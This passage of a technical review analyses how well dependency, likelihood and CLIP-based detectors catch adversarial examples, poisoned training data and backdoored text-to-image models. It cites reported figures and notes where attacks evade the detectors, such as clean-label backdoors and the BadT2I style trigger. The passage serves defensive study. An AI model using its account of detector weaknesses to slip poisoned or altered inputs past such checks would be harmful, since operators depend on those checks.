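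That result reflects more than the filter, because the defence also retrains the model to forget the suspicious images and imitate CLIP's predictions on them. When Xu and colleagues instead just continued training the poisoned model on the images they considered clean, attacks still succeeded 86.3% of the time. They don't report measured detection rates. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, at least half of the 10% of images that CLIP ranks as most suspicious must be clean, so the false positive rate is at least 5.3%.

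The defence also depends on the independent model classifying the images accurately. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP chose the right digit only 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and one attack that changed labels still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed to confuse CLIP blended images from two classes and labelled them as a third. It failed because CLIP split most of its probability between the two blended classes and gave the attacker's label a low probability. *BlackMirror* (2026) reports that stealthy backdoor attacks on text-to-image models barely lower CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt.

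### Strong links between trigger and label

In a clean-label backdoor, a cat image keeps the label "cat" and the trigger appears only on cats. Both the visible content and the trigger support the label, so an estimator should not give the pair a low score, whether it was trained on clean or poisoned data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say that VDC is unsuitable for this attack.

Xu and colleagues look for poisoned images with high PMI rather than low. They train a model on the suspicious dataset for five rounds and flag the 10% of images whose given labels have the lowest loss, which means the highest estimated PMI. This works because the model learns the simple trigger faster than it learns what cats look like. A fully trained estimator would probably give poisoned and clean cat images nearly the same score, because the exact dependency of a poisoned image cannot exceed 1/p(y) and a typical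 clean cat image is already close to that limit.

One standard method for making unlearnable examples alters each training image to minimise the model's loss on the correct label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the same as raising the estimated PMI between the image and its label. The network can then predict the labels from the added patterns and learns little about the objects.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, describe the effect as a loss of mutual information between a network's features for the clean images and its features for the altered ones. The label is not one of the two variables, so this loss does not imply that a low-dependency filter would catch the altered images.

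| CIFAR-10 training images | Accuracy on normal test images | Estimated MI between clean and altered features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| With random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Altered to minimize the loss | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Altered by their new method | 9.95% | 0.497 |

The new method makes the features of images in the same class more alike and those of images in different classes less alike. This removes much of what distinguishes images within a class, such as one cat from another, so the altered features contain less information about the original image. It also makes the label easier to predict from the altered image. The mutual information (MI) in the table can therefore fall while the dependency between the altered images and their labels stays high or rises.

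The explanation is only partly convincing. Across ten methods, the loss of MI and the loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78, but one method that reduced accuracy to 11.25% reduced MI less than another that reduced accuracy to 17.41%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues checked the pattern with four estimators, but all four use one-dimensional projections of the features, so they share the weaknesses of sliced MI, including its sensitivity to scale.

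An estimator trained on clean images might still catch some unlearnable examples. Certain methods add non-robust features, which could lower the score of the correct label if they come from another class. An operator who has only the altered dataset has no clean images to compare scores with. Every image has been changed in a way that makes its label easier to predict, so removing the lowest-scoring images may discard those on which the alteration worked least well.

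## Tests against attackers who ignore the detector

Researchers have built several detectors, most of them between 2017 and 2023, that resemble the 2020 suggestion and check the labels a target classifier assigns at test time. Some compare two predictions of the label, and others measure how probable the input is among inputs of the assigned class. Most of the tests used attackers who were unaware of the detector. Attackers later got past some of the detectors by targeting them directly.

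### Two predictions from one classifier

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) calls the first approach prediction inconsistency. An altered image may not fool every network, so networks that agree on ordinary images should often disagree on altered ones.

Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, took both predictions from the same classifier. They added a detector to MagNet, an earlier defence built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. MagNet rejects images that differ too much from their rebuilt versions and passes the rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier.

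The added detector compares the classifier's predictions for the original and the rebuilt image. Hsu and colleagues treat the ten probabilities for the original as the distribution of a label W, and those for the rebuilt image as the distribution of a label Y. They then estimate

I(W,Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. For the second term, a generator redraws the image as each of the ten classes in turn, and the classifier labels the results. The final score is the distance 1 − I(W,Y)/H(W,Y), which is 0 if each label determines the other and 1 if they are independent. The detector rejects an image if this distance is too large. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra "1 −" that would reverse the scale, but the text treats large distances as signs of an attack.)

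This is the MI between two predictions for one image, so it doesn't measure how well the image fits its label. MI also cannot exceed the entropy of W, and if the classifier gives one label a probability of 99.9%, that entropy is at most about 0.01 nats. The MI is then close to 0 whether or not anybody has altered the image. The detector therefore has to rely on dividing by the joint entropy and on good estimates of very small probabilities.

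Hsu and colleagues altered 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two attacks. They set the detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5% on 1,000 clean images. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The other attack, EAD, also penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Both have a confidence setting. At 15, the attack searches for a change that makes a wrong label's logit at least 15 higher than the true label's.

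The table gives the percentage of altered images that the defence either rejected or labelled correctly after rebuilding them. The EAD results are for the version that keeps the successful image with the smallest sum of absolute changes (the L1 rule).

| Attack and confidence | MNIST, MagNet | MNIST, with MI detector | CIFAR-10, MagNet | CIFAR-10, with MI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, 0 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
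| EAD, 10 | 17.9% | 46.9% | 26.2% | 28.4% |
| EAD, 20 | 19.6% | 45.1% | 26.8% | 29.4% |
| EAD, 40 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| C&W, 20 | 91.4% | 98.2% | 48.0% | 51.8% |

At confidence 15, the MI detector raised the share of EAD attacks stopped on MNIST from 16.2% to 47.4%. This is a large improvement at a low false positive rate, though more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Accuracy on clean MNIST images fell slightly, from 99.13% with MagNet alone to 98.63% with the MI detector added.

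On CIFAR-10, no gain was larger than 3.8 points. Hsu and colleagues suggest that MagNet already did better there, which left less room for improvement, and that their generator produced worse images for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. The first explanation doesn't fit the C&W results, where MagNet alone handled 48.0% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on MNIST, leaving far more room for improvement on CIFAR-10. The generator's quality seems the more likely cause, and a poor generator would limit any detector that has to model what a class looks like.

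### A second network

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, get the second opinion from a separate network. Their detector, MIAED, works in three steps:

1. Train an encoder that compresses each image into a code of 64 numbers.
2. Train a small network to predict the label from the code.
3. In use, reject an image if the small network and the target classifier give it different labels.

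The first step uses MI estimation. An auxiliary network learns to tell real pairs, which contain an image's features and that same image's code, from pairs in which the features come from another image. The objective is the same as in the probabilistic classifier method that Tsai and colleagues use, and the encoder trains to make the real pairs easy to recognize. A decoder must also be able to rebuild the image from the code, even with random noise added. This is meant to give an image and a slightly altered copy similar codes. Training requires neither adversarial examples nor the target classifier.

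The decision depends only on whether two labels match. Gao and colleagues discard the auxiliary network after training. Its output could be converted into the pointwise dependency between an image and its code, but that dependency involves no labels. MI estimation therefore serves here to learn better features, and its contribution on CIFAR-10 was modest. The full method caught 88.4% of PGD attacks. It also uses a related constraint on the codes, and a version without either caught 85.8%, with a slightly higher false positive rate.

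Gao and colleagues chose test images that the target classifier labelled correctly both when clean and with random noise added, but incorrectly after the attack. For PGD on CIFAR-10, this gives roughly 7,700 images, each in three versions. The clean and noisy versions count as legitimate.

| Data | Attack | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.4% | 26.4% |
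| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 90.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | PGD | 93.0% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | PGD | 98.9% | 37.8% |

The last false positive rate follows from the reported recall and accuracy. Gao and colleagues report a specificity (the share of legitimate images that the detector accepts) of 73.6% for PGD on CIFAR-10. Because the target classifier had labelled all the legitimate images correctly, every false alarm is a mistake by the small network. They acknowledge this limitation and say that the small network's accuracy is 5% to 10% below the original classifier's.

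The high recall is less impressive than it looks, because a network that chose one of ten labels at random would disagree with the attacker's label nine times in ten, giving it a recall of 90%. With 1,000 labels, its recall would be 99.9%. Gao and colleagues attribute the high recall on the full ImageNet to the low chance that two networks make the same mistake among 1,000 classes. Unlike random guessing, MIAED also accepts most legitimate images.

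The detector's reported precision on CIFAR-10, the share of flagged images that are adversarial, is 77.0%, but half of the weighted test set was adversarial. If only one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs and flag about 26,350 legitimate images. The precision would be 0.33%, or one real attack for every 300 flags.

The weak point of the 2020 suggestion is whether the estimator still responds to an altered cat as a cat, and the results offer some encouraging evidence on this. On another target classifier, recall against PGD was 87.3% at a budget of 2/255 and 87.2% at 10/255, so larger changes did not carry over to the small network more often. Some alterations may still have carried over. If the alterations had had no effect on the small network and its ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would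 have agreed with the attacker only about 3% of the time in the main CIFAR-10 test, but it agreed 11.6% of the time. The higher agreement could also arise without any effect of the attack, because a network that mistakes a cat for another animal will often choose "dog", which is also an easy label for an attacker to reach.

A threshold on estimated dependency would let the operator set the false positive rate, which comparing labels does not. The operator could compute the dependency from the small network's probability for the assigned label and choose a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues do not report how much this stricter setting would reduce recall.

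*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2025) comes closer to this. It starts from the observation that an auxiliary model tends to have low confidence in the target classifier's labels for adversarial examples and high confidence in those for normal examples. The auxiliary model has to differ from the target classifier in design or training. Since confidence in the assigned label estimates p(y|x), this observation nearly restates the 2020 suggestion when classes are balanced. The resulting detector outperformed four others and worked with both ordinary and adversarially trained target classifiers.

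### Likelihood and dependency can disagree

The other detectors threshold the class-conditional likelihood p(x|y). Pointwise dependency divides this by p(x), which can completely change how inputs rank from most to least suspicious. In an invented example, cats and dogs are equally common, and the target classifier has labelled four images "dog". The likelihoods are given relative to p(x|dog) for a typical dog photo.

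| Image labelled "dog" | Likelihood among dogs | Likelihood among cats | Pointwise dependency with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 1 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| Dog from an odd angle | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1.98 |
| Slightly altered cat | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Heavily altered cat | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 1.98 |

A dependency detector with a threshold of 1 rejects the slightly altered cat and accepts the other three images. It cannot distinguish the heavily altered cat from the dog at an odd angle, because both are a hundred times as likely among dogs as among cats. A likelihood detector can reject the heavily altered cat without rejecting either dog. But to reject the slightly altered cat, it would also have to reject the dog at an odd angle, whose likelihood is lower.

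### Kernel density for each class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimate the likelihood from an image's features in the last hidden layer of the target classifier. Their score is

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where φ(x) are the features of the new image and the sum runs over all training images xᵢ that belong to the assigned class. Each training image adds nearly 1 if its features are very close to those of the new image and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the contribution falls off. Apart from a constant for each class, K(x) estimates the class-conditional likelihood of the features.

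In an illustration on a few MNIST digits, Feinman and colleagues tracked this density through the steps of an attack similar to PGD. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around the step where the classifier changed its label. This is a problem for a dependency score computed from the same densities, because once the wrong class has the highest density among equally common classes, the ratio for that label is at least 1, and it grows as the attack continues. The likelihood under the wrong class may still be well below that of a genuine member of the class, and the kernel density detector uses this gap to flag inputs.

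Feinman and colleagues then compared each altered image with its original. On CIFAR-10, the density fell for 70.1% of images altered with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and for 92.4% of those altered with a C&W attack. It fell for 98.8% when an iterative attack continued well past the point where the label changed. Their second score, which measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, failed on that last attack, rising for only 4.0% of the images, because the attack had raised the network's confidence in the wrong label.

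These percentages come from comparing two versions of the same image, but a detector in use receives only one version and has to compare it with other images. Feinman and colleagues also tested this case, using a detector that combined both scores. Its AUROC across five attacks was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 72.2% for FGSM to 95.4% for the long iterative attack. The legitimate images included noisy ones, which makes the test more realistic. But they trained the detector on examples from the same attacks, so the results do not show how it would handle new ones.

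### Deep Bayes classifiers

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) makes the target classifier itself generative. A generative classifier models how probable the image is given each label, then picks a label by Bayes' rule. The paper's deep Bayes classifiers do this with variational autoencoders, networks that generate images from a short random code.

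They reason much as the 2020 suggestion does. If a classifier labels an altered cat "dog", then either the image is ambiguous or a perfect model would give the pair an unusually low probability. They propose three rules for rejecting an image:

- **Marginal:** p(x) is too low, so the image is unusual whatever its label.
- **Logit:** p(x,y) is too low for the assigned label, with a separate threshold for each label.
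- **Divergence:** the vector of label probabilities differs too much from the average vector for training images of the assigned class.

The first two rules provide everything needed to compute PMI, which is log p(x,y) − log p(x) − log p(y). Li, Bradshaw and Sharma threshold log p(x,y) and log p(x) separately and never take their difference. For a fixed label, p(x,y) is the class-conditional likelihood multiplied by a constant, so the logit rule is a likelihood detector.

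The divergence rule is the closest to a dependency score. Its main version computes the KL divergence Σ p̄ log(p̄/p), where p̄ is a label's average probability and p is its probability for the new image. If images labelled "7" get an average probability of almost 1 for that label, the sum is roughly −log p("7"|x), which is a constant minus the PMI, so a low PMI triggers the rule. Unlike a dependency score, the rule can also reject an image for excessive confidence. If the average vector gives "1" a probability of 1% and a new image gives it 10⁻²⁰, that label adds about 0.4 to the divergence, as much as lowering the probability of "7" to about two thirds would.

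The attacker in these tests could compute gradients through the classifier but did not know about the detector. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on clean training images and measured detection only on successful attacks. Budgets in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about 5/255.

| Classifier | Attack | Marginal | Logit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
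| Generative, MNIST | PGD, 0.2 | 50.3% | 66.3% | 91.5% |
| Generative, MNIST | C&W | 10.8% | 26.2% | 90.8% |
| Partly generative, MNIST | C&W | 9.2% | 22.4% | 99.5% |
| Partly generative, MNIST | PGD, 0.3 | 94.1% | 94.5% | 12.1% |
| Generative, airplanes and frogs | PGD, 0.05 | 12.8% | 17.4% | 40.2% |
| Generative on VGG features, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.02 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 93.1% |
| Generative on VGG features, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.05 | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

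The two rows for the partly generative classifier show the same reversal as the invented cats and dogs example. C&W makes small changes and stops close to the boundary between two classes, so the image still looks fairly normal but its label is doubtful. The divergence rule catches nearly all of these attacks, and the likelihood rules miss most of them. PGD with a budget of 0.3 changes the image so much that its likelihood falls sharply, but the label probabilities mostly resemble those of a clean digit. The likelihood rules catch nearly all of these attacks, and the divergence rule catches one in eight.

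The C&W results on MNIST need a caveat because Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that many of the successful attacks on generative classifiers produced digits that look ambiguous to people. In those cases the attacker's label is partly justified, and a detector that rejects the image is responding more to the digit's ambiguity than to the attacker's attempt to disguise it.

The likelihood rules did badly on natural images. On a two-class task of airplanes and frogs, both rules caught fewer than 20% of the PGD attacks at a budget of 0.05. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma chose this easier task because two of their fully generative designs labelled fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they modelled features from VGG16, a standard network, instead of pixels, they labelled about 90% of clean images correctly, but the likelihood rules still caught only about 20% of successful PGD attacks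 at the smallest budget, 0.01.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma see an advantage in using one model as both classifier and detector, because a separate generative model may rely on different features and miss attacks on the features the classifier uses. This argument works for a detector based on likelihood, which can be low even for the most probable label. It does not work for a dependency detector with a threshold of 1, because that detector needs a second model.

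### Thresholds on a classifier's logits

Wang and Yiu (2020), in *Classification with Rejection*, used another way to avoid weak generative models of pixels. Their method, SDIM, trains an encoder to produce features that have high mutual information with the image and follow a simple distribution for each class. It returns a label if the largest class-conditional likelihood is above a threshold and otherwise rejects the image.

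Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, adapted this to existing classifiers. SDIM-logit leaves the original classifier unchanged, feeds its logits into a small encoder and fits a Gaussian for each class to the encoder's output. This adds about 12,000 parameters to a network with 21 million. The threshold for each class is the 1st or 2nd percentile of the log-likelihoods of correctly classified training images. The score is the likelihood of the encoder's output, so two images with the same logits get the same score even if they look very different.

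With thresholds at the 1st percentile, Wang obtained these results on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Original classifier | Accuracy without rejection | Share rejected | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.01% | 4.10% | 95.64% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 95.24% | 4.19% | 97.76% |

A 1st-percentile threshold rejects 1% of the correctly classified training images, but here it rejected about 4% of the test images. Some of these rejections were useful because the classifier had mislabelled the image. The figures imply that this was true of about 260 of the 419 rejected images for ResNeXt-29, but only about 80 of 410 for ResNet-18. For ResNet-18, the detector therefore rejected about 3.5% of the correctly classified test images, more than three times the rate on the training images. The thresholds for the deep Bayes detectors also came from training images, so their false positive rates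 on new images may have been above 5%.

Wang then tested images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. On average, the ResNeXt version rejected 48.72% of them, and accuracy rose from 72.43% before rejection to 93.45% on the remaining images. About half of the rejected images had been labelled correctly. Even at the mildest level, the detector rejected 29.87%, nearly two thirds of which had been labelled correctly. A service that receives many slightly degraded photographs would therefore lose many correct labels.

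Wang generated adversarial examples using PGD with 40 steps and perturbation budgets of 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The rejection rate rose with the budget, but the paper gives the rates only in a chart. The trend is consistent with the detector flagging unusual logits. An attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to stop where the logits look typical of the wrong class, so a larger budget can push the logits further from those of the training data.

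The clearest success was in rejecting unfamiliar images. SDIM-logit with ResNet-18 rejected 98.40% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 94.24% for the original SDIM. Generative models of pixels had failed on this same pair of datasets, and an exact dependency score could not reject the house numbers outright either. The likelihood of the logits has an advantage over both methods here.

Wang also describes Ren's earlier remedy for the failure of pixel models. Ren found that an image's background largely determines its likelihood, and proposed dividing that likelihood by the likelihood under a separate background model. Pointwise dependency makes a similar correction by dividing by p(x), but p(x) depends on the objects as well as the background, so dividing by it removes more of the evidence that an object is unfamiliar.

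### Rebuilding the image from its label

Some detectors test how well an input fits its assigned class without computing a probability. *MixDefense* (2021) includes ContraNet, which rebuilds the input with a generative model that also receives the assigned label, then measures how similar the two images are in meaning. The model was trained only on clean images with their correct labels, so a cat picture labeled "dog" should produce a poor reconstruction. *MixDefense* argues that this contradiction is clearer when the alteration is smaller. ContraNet should therefore share the dependency score's strength against small changes, whereas the likelihood detectors worked better against larger ones.

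*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) describes Argos, a detector based on the expectation that p(x|correct label) is greater than p(x|adversarial label). Likelihood and dependency agree under this criterion because it compares labels for the same image, so dividing both sides by p(x) makes no difference. Argos also tends to flag unaltered images that the classifier has mislabelled, which is common among adversarial detectors, according to the paper. This helps an operator who wants to avoid wrong labels from any cause, but it also makes a flag weak evidence of an attack.

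### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports some of the strongest recent figures for a comparable test, on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The method detects inputs that a model handles differently from a trusted set of normal inputs, scoring each by its distance to its nearest neighbours. It was developed mainly to detect backdoors, and the adversarial test reused the backdoor settings.

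| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 98.2% |
| AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) | 97.2% |
| Square (changes patches without using gradients) | 88.8% |
| FGSM | 88.0% |

For comparison, the 2017 detector that combined kernel density with uncertainty reached 72.2% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, although its test used a different network and included noisy images among the legitimate ones. The new method also does worst on FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks. An AUROC of 98.2% does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

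*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also uses the target classifier's internal layers. It measures how abruptly an image's representation changes from one layer to the next, and learns which changes are normal from clean images alone. Neither detector estimates how well an image fits its label, so their results give a dependency detector a benchmark but are not direct evidence that it would perform as well.

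The generative models behind the older likelihood detectors are also out of date. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, it adds random noise, has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. A smaller error means a higher approximate p(x|y).

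The same procedure could provide a dependency score. If the model can also predict the noise without a label, PMI can be roughly estimated as the error without a label minus the error with the assigned label. A positive difference means that knowing the label helped to explain the image. For an altered cat labelled "dog", the difference should be negative, unless the alteration also misleads the diffusion model. Computing the estimate would be slow because each image requires many passes through a large network.

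## Tests with models that match images to text

CLIP, the image-text model that Xu and colleagues used to find poisoned training images, can also check the labels that a deployed classifier assigns. It needs no training for the task, because the operator only needs to write each label in words. CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, and attacks tend to transfer poorly between models trained in different ways.

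CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a text, and both vectors have length 1. Their inner product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score of image i with text k is

s(i,k) = cosine similarity / τ

where the temperature τ is a number that CLIP learns in training. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, describe how the original model learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web. A batch of N pairs contains N correct pairings and N² − N incorrect ones. Training minimizes

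−½ × average of log [ exp s(i,i) / Σₖ exp s(k,i) ] − ½ × average of log [ exp s(i,i) / Σₖ exp s(i,k) ]

The first half rewards picking the right image for each text, and the second half rewards picking the right text for each image.

### The ideal score is PMI

Contrastive training in one direction leaves an unknown term c(x) in the score, and this term can differ for each input x. CLIP's loss removes it by training the model in both directions, to choose the text for an image and the image for a text. Adding a number to all the scores of one image doesn't affect the choice of text, but it does affect the choice of image. Only adding the same constant to every score leaves both parts of the loss unchanged. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that, with unlimited data, the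 loss is lowest when the score equals the PMI between image and text plus such a constant.

This PMI is between an image and a caption, which is not quite the same as the PMI between an image and a class label. An image's exact dependency scores still average 1, but over all possible texts instead of ten labels. A photo of an airplane can therefore score low with both "Picture of a cat" and "Picture of a dog", because higher scores with other captions bring the average up to 1. If cat and dog were the only two class labels, the photo's exact scores could not both be below 1.

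Uesaka and colleagues also bound how much an imperfect score can worsen classification. If the score is always within Δ of PMI plus the constant, a classifier built from it has a cross-entropy at most 2Δ higher than one built from the ideal score. But Δ covers only images that can occur in the data, so the bound gives no guarantee for altered images.

### How far real scores fall short

PMI can be arbitrarily negative, but cosine similarity cannot go below −1. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, use this to argue that contrastive models do not need to learn PMI. Their example is a model that learns to match two edited copies of the same photograph. Copies of different photographs never occur as a pair, so their PMI is minus infinity, while the PMI of two copies of the same photograph is typically between 5 and 10. Cosine similarity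 cannot cover that range, yet it gives more useful representations than an unbounded inner product.

The argument is less of a problem for checking labels. The cosine similarity is divided by the temperature τ, so with a τ of 0.01 the scores can range from −100 to 100. Separating a label with a ratio of 10 from one with a ratio of 0.001 takes 9.2 nats, or a difference of only 0.092 in cosine similarity. However, Bizeul and colleagues show that a contrastive model can be useful without accurate PMI values, so CLIP's success at other tasks is not evidence that its scores are accurate.

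The size of the vectors also limits how accurate the scores can be. Uesaka and colleagues point out that if each vector has d numbers, a table of scores for many images and texts has a rank of at most d + 1, where the extra 1 allows for the constant. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the table. The true PMI table for everything on the web probably has a much higher rank, so some scores must be wrong.

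With ten labels, the PMI table has only ten columns, so its rank is at most ten, and vectors of a few hundred numbers have more than enough dimensions to represent it. But the same vectors must also work for every other caption. To avoid the limit that vector length places on rank, Uesaka and colleagues represent each image and text by a set of weighted points and compare the sets with a nonlinear function. These models outperformed ordinary CLIP models on average. Removing the nonlinear part restores the rank limit, but average accuracy at choosing the right label text on 13 benchmarks rose slightly, from 27.04% to 27.25%, so rank probably did not limit label matching in these models, which were trained on only 3 million pairs.

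Finite batches are a further source of error, because the MI estimate from contrastive training cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

### Comparing the image with its assigned label

Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, test a label check of this kind. Their detector, Multi-Shield, writes a prompt for each class in the form "Picture of a dog" and measures its cosine similarity with the image. The rejection score is

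R(x) = highest similarity with any class prompt − similarity with the prompt for the assigned label

If the assigned label fits best, R is 0 and Multi-Shield returns the label. Otherwise it rejects the image. This method is closer to the 2020 suggestion than Zhou and colleagues' experiment is, because it compares the assigned label's fit with that of the other labels, instead of using the classifier's full set of logits, and it decides whether to reject the image.

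Suppose that an altered cat picture has a similarity of 0.27 with "Picture of a cat" and 0.22 with "Picture of a dog", and the target classifier calls it a dog. R is then 0.05. With a τ of 0.01 and ideal training, that would be a PMI difference of 5 nats, so the pointwise dependency with the cat prompt would be about 150 times that with the dog prompt. The subtraction cancels the unknown constant, but it also removes the evidence that an image fits none of the labels, so an airplane labelled "cat" passes whenever it matches the cat prompt better than the dog prompt, even if it matches both poorly.

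Villani and colleagues tested Multi-Shield with thirteen classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10 and collections of objects, food and pets. Most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and all of the ImageNet ones already had defences such as adversarial training. The researchers attacked with AutoAttack, both in its standard form and in a version that also targets the detector. Multi-Shield rejected adversarial examples that had fooled the defended classifiers, and adding it to the original defences worked better than using those defences alone.

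Multi-Shield was almost guaranteed to bring some improvement against an attacker unaware of it, because it either returns the classifier's label or rejects the image, and so can only reduce the number of successful attacks. Its value depends on how many correct labels it rejects. With a threshold of 0, it rejects every correct label that CLIP disagrees with.

CLIP's accuracy gives a rough idea of how often such a check would reject correct labels. A CLIP model that Uesaka and colleagues trained on 12 million pairs chose the right label for 90.91% of STL-10 images. If the target classifier were perfect, a check based on that model would reject 9.09% of its labels. With a model trained on 3 million pairs, it would reject 24.76%. The original CLIP did much better than these small models, but on ImageNet it only matched a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images, according to Wen and colleagues.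 Such a network mislabels roughly one photograph in four. The target classifier would also mislabel some of those photographs, so the false positive rate would be lower than one in four, but probably still too high for most uses.

An operator could accept small positive values of R, using clean images to set the limit for each label. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Villani and colleagues instead used a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned to classify that dataset. Fine-tuning should reduce false alarms, but it trains the encoder on the same images and labels as the target classifier, which may make the encoder vulnerable to more of the same attacks.

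Attacks optimized on CLIP itself can raise an image's similarity to the text of a wrong label. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that changes of just 1/255 lowered the AUROC of a CLIP-based detector of unfamiliar images from 94.68% to below 10%.

### Generating a picture from the label

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compares the input image with a generated image instead of with text. The method gives the target model's output, either a caption or a class label, to a text-to-image model, which generates a new picture. It then measures the similarity of the two pictures using CLIP image encoders and rejects the original if the similarity is too low. For example, if an altered picture of a cat gets the label "dog", the detector compares it with a generated picture of a dog.

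Their reason is that image-text models tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words and have trouble with verbs and positions. This matters for a caption such as "a dog chasing a cat", but hardly matters for "Picture of a dog". For single labels, generating a picture adds a source of variation, because the generated dog may differ from the real one in breed, pose and background.

The table gives average similarities for two image classifiers, using ten randomly chosen encoders with a little noise added to their weights.

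| Images | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.652 | 0.688 |
| FGSM | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| PGD | 0.523 | 0.550 |
| DeepFool | 0.505 | 0.535 |
| C&W | 0.495 | 0.525 |

DeepFool looks for a very small change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. All four attacks lower the average, as the 2020 suggestion predicts. The drop is larger for captions. For the captioning model BLIP, the average fell from 0.647 to 0.375 under an attack meant to produce a caption the attacker had chosen. Such a caption can describe a different scene, whereas an attack on a classifier may only change the label from one kind of animal to another.

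The choice of encoder can matter more than the attack. With a single random encoder, the average for clean DenseNet images ranged from 0.543 to 0.740 across three noise settings, while PGD lowered it by only 0.035 to 0.120. A threshold that works for one encoder could therefore fail badly with another.

Fares and colleagues report detection accuracies of 65% to 99% across captioning, question-answering and classification models. They recommend the threshold with the largest difference between recall and false positive rate. Choosing a threshold this way requires examples of attacks and doesn't keep the false positive rate at a level the operator has chosen.

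### Prompts that do not match the picture

Backdoors in text-to-image models provide a simpler test of CLIP's scores, because nobody has disguised the generated picture to mislead CLIP. A trigger in the prompt makes the model generate something the user didn't ask for. A detector can compare the prompt with the picture, using the prompt in place of the label. If the prompt asks for a dog and the picture plainly shows a cat, the score should fall.

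*BlackMirror* tests this method as a simple baseline before introducing its own detector. The similarities below are averages, and the detection rates are for the baseline.

| Attack | Without trigger | With trigger | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed picture | 0.292 | 0.198 | 100% | 64% |
| Rickrolling, dog becomes cat | 0.318 | 0.251 | 96% | 36% |
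| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 0.321 | 0.305 | 56% | 44% |
| BadT2I, picture becomes black and white | 0.321 | 0.319 | 32% | 36% |

VillanDiffusion is the crudest of these attacks, because it replaces the whole picture. BadT2I changes only one object or the style, so a picture of a cat on a bed by a window still fits the prompt "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window" quite well. On the style attack, the baseline flagged a smaller share of backdoored pictures than of normal ones.

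With a τ of 0.01, the fall from 0.321 to 0.305 would still change the ratio by a factor of about five. The baseline fails because a difference of 0.016 is small compared with the variation in scores among normal pictures. The average score for normal pictures also depends on the prompts. It was lower for VillanDiffusion than for the other attacks, which may partly explain why the baseline caught every backdoored picture there but also flagged 64% of the normal ones.

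These results are only partly relevant to label checking. "Picture of a dog" contains almost nothing except the class, so the wrong animal should lower its score more than it would lower a full sentence's. The trigger may also affect the text score. An attack called PaaS, which inserts the string "[V]" into the prompt, lowered the average score from 0.316 to 0.213 when it turned dogs into cats. BadT2I made the same replacement using an invisible character and lowered the average score far less.

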